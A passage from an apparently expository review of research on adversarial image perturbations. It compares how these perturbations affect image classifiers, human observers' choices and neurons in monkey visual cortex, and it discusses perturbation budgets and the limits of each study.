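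Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. That share ranged from 81% to 98%. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the machine.

| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
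|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: find the picture that matches a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: which other digit did the machine see? | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
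| Photographs with a noisy patch: machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures: machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the experiments with 48 labels, where a participant who matched the machine on two of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the machine on half of the pictures.

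Still, an average of 10% is about five times chance. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few pictures accounted for much of the agreement. One picture labelled "chain-link fence" looked like one. Others shared some visible feature with the labelled object, such as the repeated rectangles of a "computer keyboard". For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

This suggested that people were using colours and shapes to rule out unlikely answers. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues showed ten of the patterns to 200 new participants, with four possible answers for each. Half of the participants chose between the network's label and three random ones, and they agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. For the other half, the three alternatives also fitted what was visible. A glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", for example, came with "lighter", "missile"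 and "table lamp". Agreement in this group was 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

People's agreement with the network depended as much on which pictures they saw as on which answers they could choose from. For each of ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues picked two patterns that the network classified with equal confidence, the one people had rated most like the object and the one they had rated least like it. Participants agreed with the network well above chance on the first kind and below chance on the second. With new static pictures, made by gradient steps from random pixels, agreement was at chance overall and not reliably above chance for any single picture.

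They also tried 20 pictures to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. If networks and people relied on similar features, pictures that fooled so many networks should have been easier for people to decipher. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were based on what other people had said the pictures looked like.

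That last comparison is severe because people will naturally prefer names that people come up with themselves. The result shows that the machine's label is seldom the best description to human eyes, but the label could still fit slightly better than most others. This weaker claim still holds after the reanalysis. People and networks respond to some of the same visible features, which often let people reject an unrelated label but rarely lead them to the machine's label unaided. Zhou and Firestone themselves say that a picture can look like a bagel without appearing to be one.

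None of this bears directly on small perturbations. An abstract pattern has no original class for an attacker to change. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice. They suggested that people may miss such perturbations because of the limits of their eyes rather than because they recognise objects differently from machines. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on changes that people see clearly, such as an altered colour or an unusual pose.

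Human vision is robust to a perturbation if either the eye or a later stage of vision discards it.

### Choosing between two nearly identical photographs

Veerabadran and colleagues tested subtle perturbations of real photographs. They showed participants two copies of the same photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both copies showed the same thing, such as an omelette, the content of the photograph could not favor either one. Both copies stayed on the screen until the participant chose, with no time limit.

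The perturbations came from an attack on six networks, with ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 at 256×256 pixels. The smallest is half the ImageNet benchmark budget. Because people took part on their own computers, the attack also had to work when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. Each person answered 96 real questions and eight check questions with obvious answers, and the experimenters excluded people who failed the checks.

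They ran three versions, numbered Experiments 2 to 4 because Experiment 1 was the reanalysed brief-viewing data. The table uses cats as the example. Bias is how far above 50% the share of choices for the predicted picture was.

| Experiment | Photograph | The two perturbations | Participants | Bias (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | More cat-like; less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
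| 3 | Something else | Towards "cat"; the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Something else | Towards "cat"; towards another category, such as "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

In Experiment 2, the attack might have made the cat more cat-like just by sharpening it. Experiment 3 avoids this problem by using the same perturbation twice, but the perturbation may be easier to see in one orientation than in the other. The adversarial copies looked more distorted than the mirrored ones, though a separate check found that people did not base their choices on the distortion.

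Experiment 4 gives the strongest evidence. Participants saw the same pair of images sometimes with the question "Which is more cat-like?" and sometimes with "Which is more truck-like?", and their choices shifted with the question. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted copy would give the same answer to both. But asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is strange, and people may interpret the question in different ways.

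The bias appeared for every target category in all three experiments and grew with the budget. It was statistically reliable even at 2/255. In Experiment 4, people chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials at that budget, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations.

The bias each picture produced in people correlated only weakly, between 0.13 and 0.29, with the bias it produced in a network not used in the attack, so the network results were a poor guide to which photographs would influence people most. But some pictures influenced separate groups of participants, so at least part of the sensitivity is shared between people. An attacker would not need to know about any particular person's brain to exploit that part.

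No direct replication of these experiments appears to have been published between 2024 and late 2026. Experiments 2 to 4 support one another because each had its own participants, but a single team ran them all, and some of its members also worked on the 2018 study. Experiment 1 adds no independent support because it uses the 2018 data.

The closest later work, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), generates pictures that lie on the boundary between two of a network's categories and uses them to steer people's choices. With natural images, this worked best for pairs such as bird and monkey or frog and turtle. Tuning a network to one person's answers improved its predictions of those answers by about two percentage points, which hints at small individual differences that an attacker could use. But these pictures are ambiguous, and steering how someone interprets an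 ambiguous picture is much easier than changing what they see in a clear photograph.

### Which networks produce the most effective perturbations

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked which properties of a network make its perturbations affect people. They compared two types, convolutional and self-attention. A convolutional network applies small filters across the image and builds up larger features in stages, a design inspired by the visual cortex. A self-attention network cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other from the start, which is quite unlike the cortex. They trained both on the same pictures, and both were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

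They first repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each type of network. People chose the predicted copy 51.5% of the time with the convolutional networks and 52.5% with the self-attention networks. Both figures were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

Experiment 5 compared the two types of network directly by showing 396 people two copies of a photograph on each trial. Both copies were perturbed towards the same category at a magnitude of 16/255, one with each type of network. People judged the copy made with the self-attention network to be the better example of the category on about 60% to 63% of trials.

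The self-attention networks rely somewhat more on shape than on texture, as people do, and their perturbations follow the edges in the photograph more closely. People also tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images, and that this is not mainly because the network resembles the brain anatomically.

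Experiment 5, however, is weaker evidence than Experiment 4. Both copies were perturbed toward the same category, so a participant who preferred the copy with more visible structure would have produced the same result. Veerabadran and colleagues ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but they did not swap the question, the control that makes Experiment 4 convincing.

The blurring layer mattered less than it had seemed to in 2018, when Elsayed and colleagues examined one cat picture and found that the attack made it less dog-like without the layer. In the later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues did not detect a reliably strong increase in people's bias when they added the layer.

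### Why a small bias is not a changed percept

The perturbations in these experiments did not make people see a different object, such as a cat instead of a vase. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, say that participants still saw the original object clearly and typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When participants named single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

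People would choose the predicted copy 52% of the time if the perturbation decided their answer on 4% of trials and they guessed on the rest. A slight bias on every trial could also produce this rate. In the model of noisy evidence above, a rate of 52% means that the two copies differ by about 0.07 standard deviations of the noise. If this whole difference counted against the correct answer when someone named a single photograph, a viewer who was wrong 1% of the time would instead be wrong about 1.2% of the time.

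The forced choice between two copies is a very sensitive test because it removes the strong evidence about what the photograph shows, so even a tiny influence from the perturbation can affect the answer. Robust accuracy is measured with that evidence present, and an influence this small would hardly change accuracy.

The bias shows that people are not completely insensitive to these perturbations. Some part of the visual system registers a change of 2/255 and treats it as weak evidence for the category the attacker chose. If people dismissed such changes as meaningless noise, as had been supposed, the changes would not favour "cat" when the question is about cats and "truck" when it is about trucks.

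### Why weak transfer does not show that people are robust

The small effects above are only lower bounds on human sensitivity, and a lower bound can be misleading, as the 2018 perturbations show. At a size of 32/255, they reduced the accuracy of the two further networks to 17% or less. When the same perturbations were added upside down, the networks still labelled between 85% and 95% of pictures correctly. Someone who had tested only the upside-down versions might have called the networks robust.

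For people, too, a perturbation computed on an ordinary classifier may be closer to the upside-down version than to the one that would work best. Making an attack stronger against networks does not necessarily make it work better on people. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between an attack's strength and its relevance to human perception.

The attacks in these experiments also appear to have been much weaker than the best available. People's responses depended on which type of network produced the perturbation, at least in Experiment 5. In the informal 2018 demonstration, the perturbed cat looked less and less like a dog as Elsayed and colleagues removed networks from the attack. If the choice of networks matters this much, a better choice could have a larger effect.

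Bartoldson and colleagues report that common attacks produce pictures that people misclassify even with enough time, and perturbations computed on adversarially trained classifiers affect people much more than those computed on ordinary ones.

These experiments still found a large difference between people and machines. Perturbations that barely influenced people controlled the answers of networks that the attacker had never used. So people clearly lack many of the weaknesses that ordinary classifiers share, but the experiments don't show how many weaknesses of their own people have.

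## Perturbations made with adversarially trained classifiers and shown to people

Attacks on ordinary classifiers reveal little about what fools people, because they mostly change detail that people barely notice. Adversarial training makes a network rely much less on such detail, so attacks on the network often produce perturbations containing things a person can recognise, such as an animal's markings. These perturbations change people's answers far more than any made with ordinary classifiers, although the largest effects occur with perturbations much larger than the standard benchmarks allow.

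### Why the gradients look like objects

If an attacker keeps adjusting a photograph to raise an ordinary network's score for "bird", the result is usually a grainy copy of the original, but if the network was adversarially trained, the result looks strikingly like a bird. Researchers say that adversarially trained networks have perceptually aligned gradients.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference with an invented classification task. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is a small number η for class +1 and −η for class −1.

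With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, one weak feature has the right sign only about 52% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the weak features, because their average is right more often than the strong feature. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 moves the mean of that average from 0.04 to −0.04, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. The same attack cannot change the strong feature's sign, because that would take a shift of more than 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for simple linear classifiers, adversarial training leads to a classifier that uses the strong feature and stays 95% accurate under attack.

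The accurate classifier's gradient is spread thinly over 10,000 weak features, while the robust classifier's gradient lies entirely along the strong feature. In a photograph, the weak features might be faint regularities in the pixel values, and the strong ones might be shapes and markings that people also use. Attacks follow the gradient, so an attack on a robust network has to alter the shapes and markings.

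Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a more geometric account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that natural images occupy a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. Moving along the surface turns one realistic picture into another, and moving off it adds something like static. For a very small change u, the network's output changes by the dot product of the gradient and u. So if we nudge the image at random in all directions, the share of the network's squared response that comes from off-surface nudges equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. A network that barely reacts to static must have a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface, where the recognisable changes are.

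Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. Training therefore mostly removes sensitivity to changes off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues also found that too much robustness reduces both accuracy and the alignment of the gradients.

Other ways of making a network robust produce the same kind of gradient. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found these gradients with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the image. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) shows the converse, that training a network to have aligned gradients can make it more robust. Aligned gradients therefore seem to be linked to robustness itself rather than to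 one training method.

### A choice among nine animals

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On each trial, participants saw a picture about 6 cm wide (if they sat 60 cm away) for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen for another 200 milliseconds, with no mask. They then chose, with no time limit, among nine buttons labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

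The perturbations came from four versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. One was trained normally and the other three adversarially, at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The experimenters made one untargeted perturbation of each starting photograph and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other animals. They repeated this at 14 budgets.

They also tested the perturbations on a second network of each type, with the same architecture and training budget but a different random initialization. This transfer test is a fairer comparison with people than a white-box attack.

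Online participants sometimes stop paying attention, so each session of 130 trials included ten on which the picture was simply a blue circle or triangle. Anyone who got these wrong was presumably guessing. If a participant guesses among the nine buttons on a share γ of trials, and would otherwise choose some answer with probability p, the experimenter observes the rate

p̂ = (1 − γ)p + γ/9

and can recover p as (p̂ − γ/9)/(1 − γ). The correction makes little difference here. The median participant had a γ of zero and the mean was 4.9%, at which an observed rate of 60% becomes 62.5%.

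### How far people's answers moved

Perturbations made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. With the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph when the perturbations shown to people had a budget of 30.

This figure is ambiguous on its own, because people guessing among nine buttons would miss the original animal 89% of the time if the perturbation had merely made the pictures illegible. The targeted perturbations rule out this explanation. At the same perturbation budget, people chose the animal that the attacker had picked in advance on about 60% of trials, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

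Even a baseline of 11% is too high. When Gaziv and colleagues showed people clean photographs, they were wrong 11.6% of the time. If those errors were spread evenly over the eight other animals, people would have chosen each wrong animal about 1.5% of the time.

The attack's success did not depend much on the starting picture. The target rate was 51% for pictures of the same animals from a different source and 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. It was 70% when the starting picture was random noise, though the results for some animals often looked unconvincing.

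The method also worked, though somewhat less well, for animals outside the original nine, such as koalas and octopuses. For these, the experimenters changed each picture to bring the network's internal responses to it closer to the average of its responses to 60 example photographs. When they aimed at two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, people's answers tended to divide between the two.

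Perturbations were much weaker when the guide network was trained at a budget of 1 than at 3, and training at 10 brought no further gain. The excessive robustness that Srinivas and colleagues describe may explain why. A network trained at 10 may also be insensitive to some changes that people respond to, in which case an attack on it would waste part of its budget.

Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as the second network's. People may be that much more robust, but the attack probably transfers less well to them than to the second network, which has the same architecture, training images and training method as the attacked network. A brain shares none of these. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower bounds on human sensitivity.

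Reznik and colleagues caution that perturbations can transfer even between two systems that correspond only partly, so successful transfer does not show that people and networks have the same category boundaries. This limits what we can conclude from the experiment about networks as models of the brain, but the perturbations still changed people's answers, whatever the reason.

The study appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, and its supplement describes a further test of viewing time, using untargeted perturbations at a budget of 20. Disruption rates were much the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and at shorter times they were modestly higher or no higher. Since 800 milliseconds is long enough for feedback in the brain and an eye movement or two, neither seems to protect people from these perturbations.

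The same result could also mean that the perturbation actually drew a new animal, since people would then keep giving the new answer however long they looked.

### Whether a budget of 30 counts as small

A year before the study appeared, members of the same laboratory had argued that fooling people with budgets of this size proves little. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* that above an ℓ2 budget of 20 it is "trivially feasible" to fool people by pasting the target object into the picture. They cited a demonstration by Tramèr and colleagues, and were discussing earlier experiments, including the one by Elsayed and colleagues. The study's budget of 30 is 1.5 times that threshold and ten times the usual training budget.

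Two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance, which is 16,900 when squared. Squared ℓ2 distances add up across pixels, so replacing a share s of one photograph with the matching part of another produces a squared distance of roughly 16,900 × s. An ℓ2 budget of ε therefore allows pasting over a share of at most about ε²/16,900.

| ℓ2 budget | Share of the picture an attacker can replace | Size of a square patch at 224×224 |
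|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05% | 5×5 pixels |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17×17 pixels |
| 20 | 2.4% | 34×34 pixels |
| 30 | 5.3% | 52×52 pixels |

A patch of 52 by 52 pixels can hold a small but recognisable animal, and an attacker could do better by choosing an animal whose colours match the background. A budget of 3 is too small to add a recognisable animal.

Gaziv and colleagues give two answers to the objection that 30 is too large. One is that random noise of this size barely affects people. In the noise test behind this estimate, the error rate was 13.4% with noise of size 30 and 11.6% without, and the standard errors of 3.0 and 2.6 points are larger than the difference. The perturbation's effect at this size must therefore come from its direction.

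However, that is a lenient standard for smallness, because random noise almost never changes an image in a meaningful way. The noise has the same ℓ2 size as the 52-by-52 patch, which is clearly visible.

The other answer is an interpolation baseline, in which the experimenters moved the starting picture in a straight line towards a random photograph of the target animal until they had used up the budget. People chose the target no more often than they did for unperturbed pictures, at any budget up to 30. Moving a picture towards a photograph of a dog is therefore not enough to make people see a dog, so the network must contribute to the effect.

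But interpolation uses the perturbation budget inefficiently. A budget of 30 covers only a fraction of the distance between two photographs, so the result is the original with a faint copy of the other over it. Pasting concentrates the same budget in one small area, where the new object can appear at full strength. The baseline therefore rules out crude blending but doesn't test pasting. A fair control would have been a set of pictures with a target animal pasted in at the same budget, which the study did not include.

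Pasting does not fully explain the results. A small dog in the corner of a photograph of a turtle gives people a reason to answer "dog", but the turtle is still in view, and people were told to choose the category that best described the picture. To move 90% of answers away from the original animal, the perturbation has to weaken the original as well as add something. The perturbations apparently reused what was already in the picture, and they were too small to paint over the animal.

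Still, many of the pictures at a budget of 30 are probably invalid images, such as pictures of turtles that now look more like dogs. In those cases, the experiment shows how little an attacker needs to alter a picture to change what it depicts. That is surprising, but it is different from a viewer failing to see what is there.

### What remains at benchmark budgets

The argument from human vision concerns the much smaller perturbation budgets that benchmarks use. At the ImageNet benchmark's limit, an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, the perturbations lose most of their effect on people.

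Gaziv and colleagues ranked their guide networks by the smallest budget at which more than 10% of people's answers named the target. For the network trained at 3 this was about 9, and for the one trained at 10 it was about 11. Interpolation needed 47, and the ordinary network never reached the threshold. These numbers come from drawing lines between the budgets actually tested, and the 47 lies outside the range of 0 to 30 given for the calculation, so they are best read as approximate. With a threshold of 9, the results for the best network look like this:

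| ℓ2 budget | Average change per pixel value | Relative to the ImageNet benchmark's 6.1 | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0/255 | Half | Under 10% |
| 5 | 3.3/255 | Slightly less | Under 10% |
| 10 | 6.6/255 | 1.6 times | Just over 10% |
| 15 | 9.9/255 | 2.5 times | Between 10% and 60% |
| 30 | 20/255 | 5 times | About 60% |

For untargeted perturbations, the study plots the rates at each budget as curves. Gaziv and colleagues have also released the images and anonymised answers, so anyone can calculate exact values. The factor of two between people and the second network suggests, roughly, that an attack at the benchmark's 6.1 should disrupt people about as often as an attack of size 3 disrupts that network. The network was trained to resist attacks of size 3.

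The headline figures of 90% and 60% are therefore weak evidence about human robust accuracy on a standard benchmark. The result near the threshold may be more informative. At a budget of about 9, one and a half times the benchmark's, the share of answers naming one particular wrong animal rose from perhaps 1.5% to 10%. The attacker had no information about the viewer's brain, and a perturbation computed on the viewer might reach the same rate within the benchmark budget.

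Some perturbations are too small for people to notice. Guo and colleagues showed people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were completely identical. With a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1, designed to affect neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, people were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A perturbation that people can't see is unlikely to change how they classify a picture, at least for perturbations of this kind and viewing times of a tenth of a second.

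The benchmark also measures perturbation size in ℓ∞, whereas nearly all of this evidence uses ℓ2. Gaziv and colleagues inspected the pictures themselves and thought perturbations made under the two limits looked about equally effective. But networks adversarially trained with ℓ∞ were much worse for finding perturbations that affect people, so the networks that score best on the ℓ∞ leaderboard may not be the best ones for this purpose.

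### Perturbations that help people

Run in the opposite direction, the same procedure can make a picture look more like what it already shows. This avoids much of the problem of invalid images, since the correct answer stays the same. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this with 62 people, who saw photographs for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of animal. They identified 75% of the unmodified pictures correctly. Accuracy rose with the perturbation budget and reached 84% at an ℓ2 budget of 20, which eliminated more than a third of the errors.

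Three conventional image enhancement methods, which adjust contrast and lighting, did not improve accuracy, even though they changed the pictures more, with average ℓ2 sizes of 26, 43 and 106. This is another sign that the ℓ2 norm is a poor measure of how a change affects people.

*L-WISE* also comes closest to replicating the 2023 study. Talbot and colleagues tested that study's guide networks on new participants at a budget of 20. The network trained at 3 again gave the most effective perturbations, ahead of those trained at 1 and 10, and the ordinary network's perturbations had a negligible effect. An adversarially trained vision transformer, a network built on self-attention, worked about as well as the best ResNet-50, so the effect does not depend on one architecture. The two studies share two authors, so this is a repetition within one laboratory, and the task was somewhat different.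 The same laboratory has since studied neurons in Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*.

The main purpose of *L-WISE* was to teach novices to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. The novices got feedback after each training picture. The experimenters started one group on easier pictures enhanced at a budget of 8, halved the budget after every 16 trials, and ended the training with unmodified pictures. Everyone then took a test on unmodified pictures that had not been selected for easiness.

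On the moths, this group scored 60% and a control group 47%, with chance at 25%. On the skin lesions, the scores were 47% and 38%. Most of the gain came from enhancing the pictures: people who got enhancement without the selection of easy pictures scored 58% on the moths and 45% on the skin lesions. People applied what they learned from the perturbations to ordinary photographs, which suggests that the perturbations were not a trick that worked only on altered pictures. In the moths, for example, the enhancement enlarged the distinctive wing spots of one species.

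A larger perturbation budget was worse for teaching. In a pilot experiment on skin lesions that started with a budget of 20, the enhanced group did no better on the test than the controls. Talbot and colleagues suspect that people had learned exaggerated features and could not find them in natural pictures. They also noticed that some perturbations added things to the picture, such as what looked like an extra antelope in the foreground of a photograph of antelopes. This supports the suspicion that the perturbations in the 2023 study sometimes added a likeness of the target animal.

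The learning experiments give some of the best evidence of an effect at small budgets. One group saw the enhanced pictures in shuffled order, at budgets of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. For both moths and skin lesions, people answered correctly more often when the budget was larger, even though they could look at each picture for up to ten seconds. All but the largest of these budgets are below the ImageNet benchmark's 6.1, but the analysis does not show the smallest budget that made a difference.

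These people were beginners, though, with little evidence of their own, so a small perturbation could easily change their answers. A benchmark for robust accuracy mostly uses pictures that people recognise with confidence, and its perturbations push away from the right answer.

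## Recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and humans

Electrode recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, whose object recognition closely resembles ours, can help show where in the brain a perturbation loses its effect, whereas experiments on people's answers show only whether it works. The recordings also let an attacker fit a model to the neurons under attack, which comes closer to a white-box attack than using an unrelated classifier does.

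Most of these experiments record from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Signals pass through about six stages before they reach it, and many of its neurons respond to complex things such as faces or hands. Similarly, the units in a classifier network's last layer before the output respond to complex features, and the output layer takes a weighted sum of their responses for each category. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that simple weighted sums of IT firing rates predict how well people recognise objects, and treat IT as loosely equivalent to that last layer. Earlier stages also correspond, according to the review of past work in *STSBench*: early network layers predict the responses of the first visual area of the cortex, and later layers predict those of IT.

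### Visible perturbations of faces

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to make human faces look like monkey faces, among other changes. They recorded from electrodes in two monkeys' face patches, the parts of IT that respond much more to faces than to other objects. They fitted an ordinary network to the responses of 22 neurons, then altered each human face until the network predicted the neurons' typical response to monkey faces. To interpret the recordings, they trained a decoder, a simple program that used the neurons' responses to distinguish unaltered human and monkey faces with about 98% accuracy.

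At the largest perturbation size, the decoder classified 19% of the altered human faces as monkey faces. People who looked at the same pictures for at least a second answered "monkey" 64% of the time. Control pictures, such as blurred faces or faces with an upside-down perturbation, fooled people at most about 14% of the time on average. Perturbations made by attacking 14 ordinary networks had almost no effect on the neurons or on people.

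These perturbations to grey pictures were large, with an average change per pixel of between 14/255 and 28/255, compared with 4/255 for the ImageNet benchmark. Guo and colleagues convert this to an ℓ2 size of 21 to 43 by counting each grey pixel as three equal colour values. Counting each pixel once gives 12 to 25.

Yuan and colleagues also report that fooling people took more than 100 times as much change to an image as fooling ordinary networks. They measured change as mean squared error, so the factor is about 11 to 19 in ℓ2 terms. They add that this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because networks are much easier to attack.

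### Six days of attacking and refitting

Guo and colleagues wanted to test neurons with perturbations as small as those in machine benchmarks. They recorded from 21 sites in IT, where a site is an electrode that picks up several neighbouring neurons. For site i, image x and budget ε, they defined the sensitivity as

s_i(x, ε) = maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r_i(x) − r_i(x + δ)|

where r_i is the site's response, the number of spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appears. They averaged this over many images and divided it by σ_i, the standard deviation of the site's responses to different clean photographs. The result is the normalised sensitivity. A value of 1 means that the worst perturbation moves the response by one standard deviation. For comparison, if the responses follow a bell curve, swapping one photograph for an unrelated one moves the response by 1.13 standard deviations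 on average.

Dividing by σ_i makes it possible to compare neurons, which respond in spikes per second, with network units, whose outputs have no natural scale.

Nobody can compute the maximum for a real neuron, so the experimenters searched for large values by attacking a model of the sites and improving it every day:

1. Start with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2, and let weighted sums of units in one of its late layers stand for the 21 sites. The weights are random at first.
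2. Take a batch of photographs (on the first day, one from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories). Attack the model with PGD for each site separately, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it, and keep the attack with the larger predicted effect.
3. Show the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures in shuffled order, each for 100 milliseconds and followed by 100 milliseconds of grey, while it looks at a fixed point. A session lasts about five hours.
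4. Refit the whole model to the responses recorded that day.
5. Return to step 2 the next day with new photographs.

If an attack exploits a quirk of the model that the neurons don't share, it fails on the monkey, and refitting the model corrects the quirk. At a budget of 1, the perturbations changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second. Adding random noise or blending in a photograph from another category had much smaller effects, which helps explain why neuroscientists hadn't noticed this sensitivity before.

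### How the sites compared with network units

On average, perturbations moved the last-layer units of an ordinary ResNet-50 by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than those units, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two networks adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3.

At each of the 21 sites, the response change grew reliably as the budget rose from 1 to 10, so the effect did not come from a few unusual neurons. At three sites tested more closely with 100 photographs, the change also grew for most of the photographs, so an attacker does not need to search for a vulnerable one.

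The perturbations could also override a site's apparent preference. The experimenters found the ImageNet categories that drove each site most and least, then perturbed pictures from the least preferred category to raise the response. At one site, where dogs were a non-preferred category, a budget of about 2.5 made pictures of dogs drive the neurons as strongly as pictures from a preferred category. Across 17 sites, the budget needed averaged 4.0 (standard deviation 1.6), which is below the ImageNet benchmark's limit of about 6.1.

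At a perturbation budget of 10, altered pictures from non-preferred categories produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred categories. The altered pictures usually did not look like anything from the preferred categories.

People did little better than guessing when they tried to detect perturbations of size 1. But reversing a site's preference took perturbations of size 2.5 or more, so this test does not show that changes that large are invisible.

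The neural figures are lower bounds for two reasons. First, the attack used an imperfect model of the sites, while the network units faced white-box attacks with 100 random starts each. Second, the way Guo and colleagues averaged the responses can underestimate sensitivity. Neurons fire differently each time the same picture is shown, so the average size of the difference between two recordings is above zero even if the perturbation does nothing. To avoid treating this noise as sensitivity, the researchers counted each change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model predicted and negative otherwise. Random changes then cancel out, but every wrong prediction lowers the estimate.

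A better attack could therefore only widen the gap between the sites and the adversarially trained units. Guo and colleagues conclude that there may be no basis for the widespread belief that copying the brain's representations would make a classifier robust.

However, the comparison is narrow. It covers 21 sites in a region with roughly ten million neurons. It also measures perturbations with only one norm, and the networks had been trained to resist exactly this kind of perturbation. The ranking could be different for other image changes.

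The experiment also captured mostly the early response, because each picture lasted only 100 milliseconds and the count stopped at 170 milliseconds. If feedback from other areas later brought the neurons back towards their normal activity, the experiment would have missed it.

Most importantly, a unit's sensitivity to a perturbation doesn't show that the monkey would misidentify the image. The monkey's only task was to keep its eyes still, so the experiment didn't test what it saw.

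### Steering several sites at once

A decision depends on many neurons, so an attacker must control more than one to change it. In 2025 Gaziv and colleagues tested this kind of control in six experiments with three monkeys, typically recording about ten sites at a time. On the first day they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted the same kind of adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Guo and colleagues had used and computed perturbations for new photographs, which they tested the next day.

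With n sites, the response to a picture is a point in n dimensions, and a perturbation moves it by some vector Δ. The experimenters chose a target direction û, a vector of length 1, and split the movement into a wanted and an unwanted part:

wanted = Δ · û

unwanted = ‖Δ − (Δ · û)û‖ / √(n − 1)

They rescaled the responses so that one unit, σ, is a standard deviation of the normal response to photographs. A site's usual range from lowest to highest is then about 4σ.

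The simplest goal was to raise the response at one recording site without changing the responses at the others. In a test with seven sites and 50 photographs, the perturbations raised responses at three targeted sites by averages of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, while responses at untargeted sites typically changed little. At two of the three targeted sites, the average response to the perturbed photographs was higher than the response to any clean photograph.

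Harder goals involved several sites at once. Over four experiments with ten target directions each, the wanted movement was typically 2.7σ, and the ratio of wanted to unwanted movement was 2.6 to 1 on a single picture. This ratio uses the average unwanted movement per direction, which is the total divided by √(n − 1). With ten sites, the total is three times that average, so it was slightly larger than the wanted movement. But the unwanted movement pointed in different directions for different pictures, so it partly cancelled out over a series, and the ratio rose to 4.9 to 1.

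The method also worked on sequences of eight cropped views of a scene, which imitated the way eyes jump around. The experimenters computed a separate perturbation for each crop. This seems necessary, because their model predicted that a single perturbation would have no net effect when added to different pictures. To influence someone whose eyes were moving freely, an attacker would therefore have to know where that person was about to look.

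Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye and left tests of perception to future work. Their optimisation penalised unwanted neural changes but not large pixel changes. The results therefore show how precisely an attacker can steer IT neurons, but not the smallest pixel change needed to do so.

### Models of human brain scans

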